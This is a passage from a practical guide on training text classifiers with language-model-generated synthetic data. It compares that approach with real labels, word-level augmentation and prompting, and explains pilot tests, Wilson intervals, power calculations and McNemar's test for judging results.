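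| Task | Real data | Synthetic, no examples in the prompt | Synthetic, real examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Spam | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Classifiers trained on synthetic data scored within a few points of those trained on real data on the objective tasks, but usually fell far short on the subjective ones. Subjectivity can't fully explain the gap, because a classifier trained on real data scored 97% on humour. The labels in that dataset were therefore easy to predict from the text, and GPT-3.5's texts must have lacked whatever features made them so.

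Irony is the exception, since training on synthetic texts based on real examples worked better than training on real data. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are good at this kind of informal, creative writing. But Piedboeuf and Langlais found that ChatGPT's texts made BERT worse at detecting irony. They started from about 20 real examples, whereas Li and colleagues drew the examples for their prompts from a tenth of the real training set. A developer with few labels may therefore not get the better result.

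Within most tasks, classifiers trained on synthetic data were also more accurate on texts whose labels people agreed about. Li and colleagues measured agreement as the share of annotators who chose the most common label for each text. It averaged 0.80 for news topics and 0.57 for the sentiment of financial news. A developer can measure it by having a few colleagues label the same 50 texts. Low agreement suggests that synthetic data may work less well, and it may also mean that the classes need better definitions.

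Some classes are hard because the people who labelled them followed a rule that the class name doesn't convey. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced classifiers from 24 recent papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer. They prompted Jev with the papers' own definitions and no examples. It matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. These included five of the six test sets with two labels, but none of the five with more than 300. Most of the 12 had self-explanatory label names.

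On the other 34, the most common problem was an unstated rule, which the researchers judged to be the main cause in 18 cases. In one dataset of hateful posts, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. They gave this label to 150 test posts, while Jev gave it to 85. The researchers also tried models from three other companies on test sets with this problem, and the models did worse than the published methods every time.

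The label check can't reveal a rule that the model hasn't learned, so the developer should put any special rules in the prompts. In the same study, stating the rules raised Jev's score by 2.5 points on average. Real labels helped much more. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 500 of them closed 97% of the gap between Jev and the published method on the median task.

A small model trained on real examples can still outperform a much stronger one. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025, later updated with newer models), a 3-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned with LoRA scored 3.3 and 3.7 points higher on two sets of patents than Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples in its prompt.

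### Human labels and cheaper methods

Generating text is also only worthwhile if it helps more than other uses of the same time and money. Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues compared it with more human labelling in *The Parrot Dilemma* (2023). They started with a tenth of the real data for ten social-science tasks, then added either human-labelled texts or texts written by GPT-4 or Llama 2. On tasks with two classes or with classes of similar size, the human-labelled texts worked as well as the generated ones or better, even in small amounts.

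Synthetic texts did better than human-labelled additions on two tasks with many classes of unequal size, one with nine kinds of social relationship and the other with 13 emotions. But the researchers generated equal numbers of synthetic texts for each class, while the human-labelled additions kept the original imbalance. The advantage may therefore have come from the extra examples of rare classes, which a developer could also supply with real texts if enough could be found.

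El-Hajjami and Salinesi found mixed results even within one subject. Training on their synthetic data instead of real software requirements raised F1 by 7.8 points for security requirements and 15.4 for defects, but lowered it by 7.9 for quality requirements and 9.5 for functional ones. They used the best of several synthetic datasets for each task, which favours synthetic data.

A developer can also make new examples with simple word edits. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2024) compared paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with an older method, in which BERT inserts plausible words into existing texts. Across 267,300 training runs, the two methods usually did not differ significantly. With 5 to 20 real examples per class, paraphrases raised the accuracy of fully fine-tuned classifiers by 2% to 11% relative to word insertion.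 With 30 or more, the advantage shrank to 0.5% to 4%.

Making 15 versions of each of 100 examples per class cost about $5 with a language model and $0.30 with word insertion. Cegin and colleagues concluded that the language model was worth the money only when real examples were very scarce, as they are for the developer with four per class. Their test probably understates what a language model can do, because the model only rewrote existing texts. In Piedboeuf and Langlais's experiments, entirely new texts helped much more than paraphrases.

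Prices have also fallen. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025), a study of grading short answers, reports a cost of 45 cents for about 1,000 examples from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some tasks require generating many more examples than are kept. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that two grammatical labelling tasks often required generating 3 to 25 times the number of examples needed. At the Gemini price, 1,000 usable examples would cost only about $11 even if 25 times as many had to be generated. A developer's main expense is now the human time spent checking examples and building a test set.

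### A pilot test

Since published results vary so much, the developer should run a small trial before committing to the method:

1. Have the model write about 125 questions, split evenly between the classes.
2. Have a person label them without seeing the intended labels.
3. Run the label check on all 125 and record which ones it keeps.
4. Estimate the label error rate *p* and the keep rates *φ* and *ψ*.
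5. If those look acceptable, generate the full set, train the classifier, and compare it with the alternatives on real questions.

Suppose the person finds that 33 of the 125 intended labels are wrong, as Patwa and colleagues did with the unfiltered TREC questions. Suppose also that the check keeps 60 of the 92 correctly labelled questions and 5 of the 33 wrongly labelled ones.

| Quantity | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
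|---|---|---|---|
| Label error rate before the check (*p*) | 33 of 125 | 26% | 19% to 35% |
| Correct labels kept (*φ*) | 60 of 92 | 65% | 55% to 74% |
| Wrong labels kept (*ψ*) | 5 of 33 | 15% | 7% to 31% |
| Label error rate after the check | 5 of 65 | 8% | 3% to 17% |

The check is clearly useful here because, even with *ψ* at 31% and *φ* at 55%, it would keep a smaller share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones. The number of errors it would leave is much less certain.

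These are Wilson intervals. If a share *s* of *n* questions has some property, the interval runs between the two values of

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this formula or a Bayesian one for small samples. In their simulations, the more familiar interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, instead of the intended 95%. If a check keeps all six of six questions, the familiar interval has no width at all, as if six questions had settled the matter.

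The choice of formula matters most when errors are rare. Suppose 5 of 125 labels are wrong. The familiar interval runs from 0.6% to 7.4%, the Wilson interval from 1.7% to 9.0%, and the interval from a more cautious exact method from 1.3% to 9.1%. If those five were the only wrong labels in the pilot and the check kept one of them, the Wilson interval for *ψ* would run from 4% to 62%, which is too wide to show much about how well the check works. But the developer may not need a check when there are so few errors to remove.

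The final comparison should include both in-context learning with the same 24 questions and a current strong model prompted with the class definitions and any special rules. If either is accurate enough, training a classifier makes sense only for speed, privacy or cost. Cost may not matter much at low volumes. Jev's median price in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests was $0.05 per 1,000 items, so classifying 10,000 questions a month would cost about 50 cents.

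The comparison also needs a duplication control, like the one Yousefiramandi and Cooney used, and a classifier trained on unchecked synthetic questions. All the methods should be tested on the same held-out real questions.

### How many test questions are enough

If the classifier answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, and the Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from 71% to 87%. Results for a single class are far less certain: if it answers 14 of 17 questions from one class correctly, the interval for that class runs from 59% to 94%.

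Comparing two classifiers is harder still. Suppose one is right 79% of the time and the other 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, with a separate set of test questions for each classifier, the developer needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.79 × 0.21 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.04² ≈ 1,700

questions for each, or about 3,500 in all. A larger difference takes fewer. For the 11 points that filtering added on TREC, the same formula gives about 250 for each classifier.

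Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends testing both models on the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Some questions are hard for every model, so this removes much of the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Only the questions that exactly one classifier gets right affect the measured difference. If *d* is their share and *δ* is the difference in accuracy, the number of questions needed is about

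(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *δ*²)/*δ*².

| Questions that only one classifier gets right | Questions needed to tell 79% from 75% |
|---|---|
| 35.5% (unrelated mistakes) | 1,730 |
| 20% | 970 |
| 12% | 580 |
| 6% | 290 |

Even if the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, sharing the questions halves the total. Classifiers trained on overlapping data usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the total further.

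McNemar's test is the standard method for this comparison. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) uses it to calculate how large a test set has to be. Suppose the new classifier gets 80 of 100 questions right and in-context learning gets 70. If the two were equally good and had answered different questions, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Now suppose they answered the same questions, with 14 that only the new classifier got right and 4 that only in-context learning got right. If the two were equally good, each of those 18 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time.

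Card and colleagues also warn that statistically significant differences in small tests tend to be larger than the true differences. A 10-point lead on 100 questions is therefore better evidence that the new classifier is ahead than of how far ahead it is.

Using the same questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs, so the developer should also average each classifier's results on each question over several runs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), typical pairs of language models had to differ by 11 points on a 164-problem programming test to be reliably distinguished when analysed separately, and by 8 when compared problem by problem. Averaging over many answers to each problem as well reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Those models gave varying answers to the same problem, so a classifier that always gives the same answer may benefit less. Each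 repetition of the method under test should also use a newly generated set of synthetic questions, because one lucky set could make the method look better than it is.

A developer with several hundred real questions for a test set could train on them instead. In Patwa and colleagues' tests on TREC, LoRA with 25 real questions per class did better than the synthetic method with both sizes of Vicuna. A developer who can label 300 real questions should probably train on half of them and test on the rest. If only 100 are available, a test can still reveal a large gain or a serious failure, but it can't establish whether a difference of 4 points is real.

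### Signs of failure

The check may reject far more questions from one class than from the others. Suppose it keeps 60% of the questions in five classes but only 15% in the "description" class. To get 21 questions per class, the model then has to write about 140 description questions, compared with 35 for each of the other classes. The finished dataset looks balanced, so the developer has to look at the keep rate for each class to notice. If a person finds that most of the rejected questions had the right label, the checker doesn't recognise the class properly, and the questions it keeps may all be of the most obvious kind. If most had the wrong label, the model is writing questions that don't fit the class. Sometimes a model produces nothing at all for a class, as when Llama 2 couldn't supply the offensive Danish comments that Møller and colleagues needed.

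**Agreement is high but accuracy is low.** If the check had kept 89 of the 92 correct labels in the pilot and 30 of the 33 wrong ones, it would have agreed with 95% of the intended labels, but a quarter of the labels it kept would have been wrong. Generating more questions won't correct these repeated mistakes, but a clearer definition or real examples of the mislabeled cases might.

**More synthetic text makes no difference.** The developer can train on 5, 10 and 21 synthetic questions per class to see whether accuracy is still rising. If it has levelled off, more questions of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the developer's time is better spent adding new attributes or real questions. Large swings between training runs can hide the trend, and if runs end with accuracy near random guessing, the settings probably need changing first.

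**Accuracy improves only on synthetic questions.** The developer can hold back some synthetic questions and test the classifier on both those and real ones. If accuracy rises from 85% to 96% on the synthetic questions but stays at 74% on the real ones, the classifier has learned how the language model writes questions or its mistakes about the classes.
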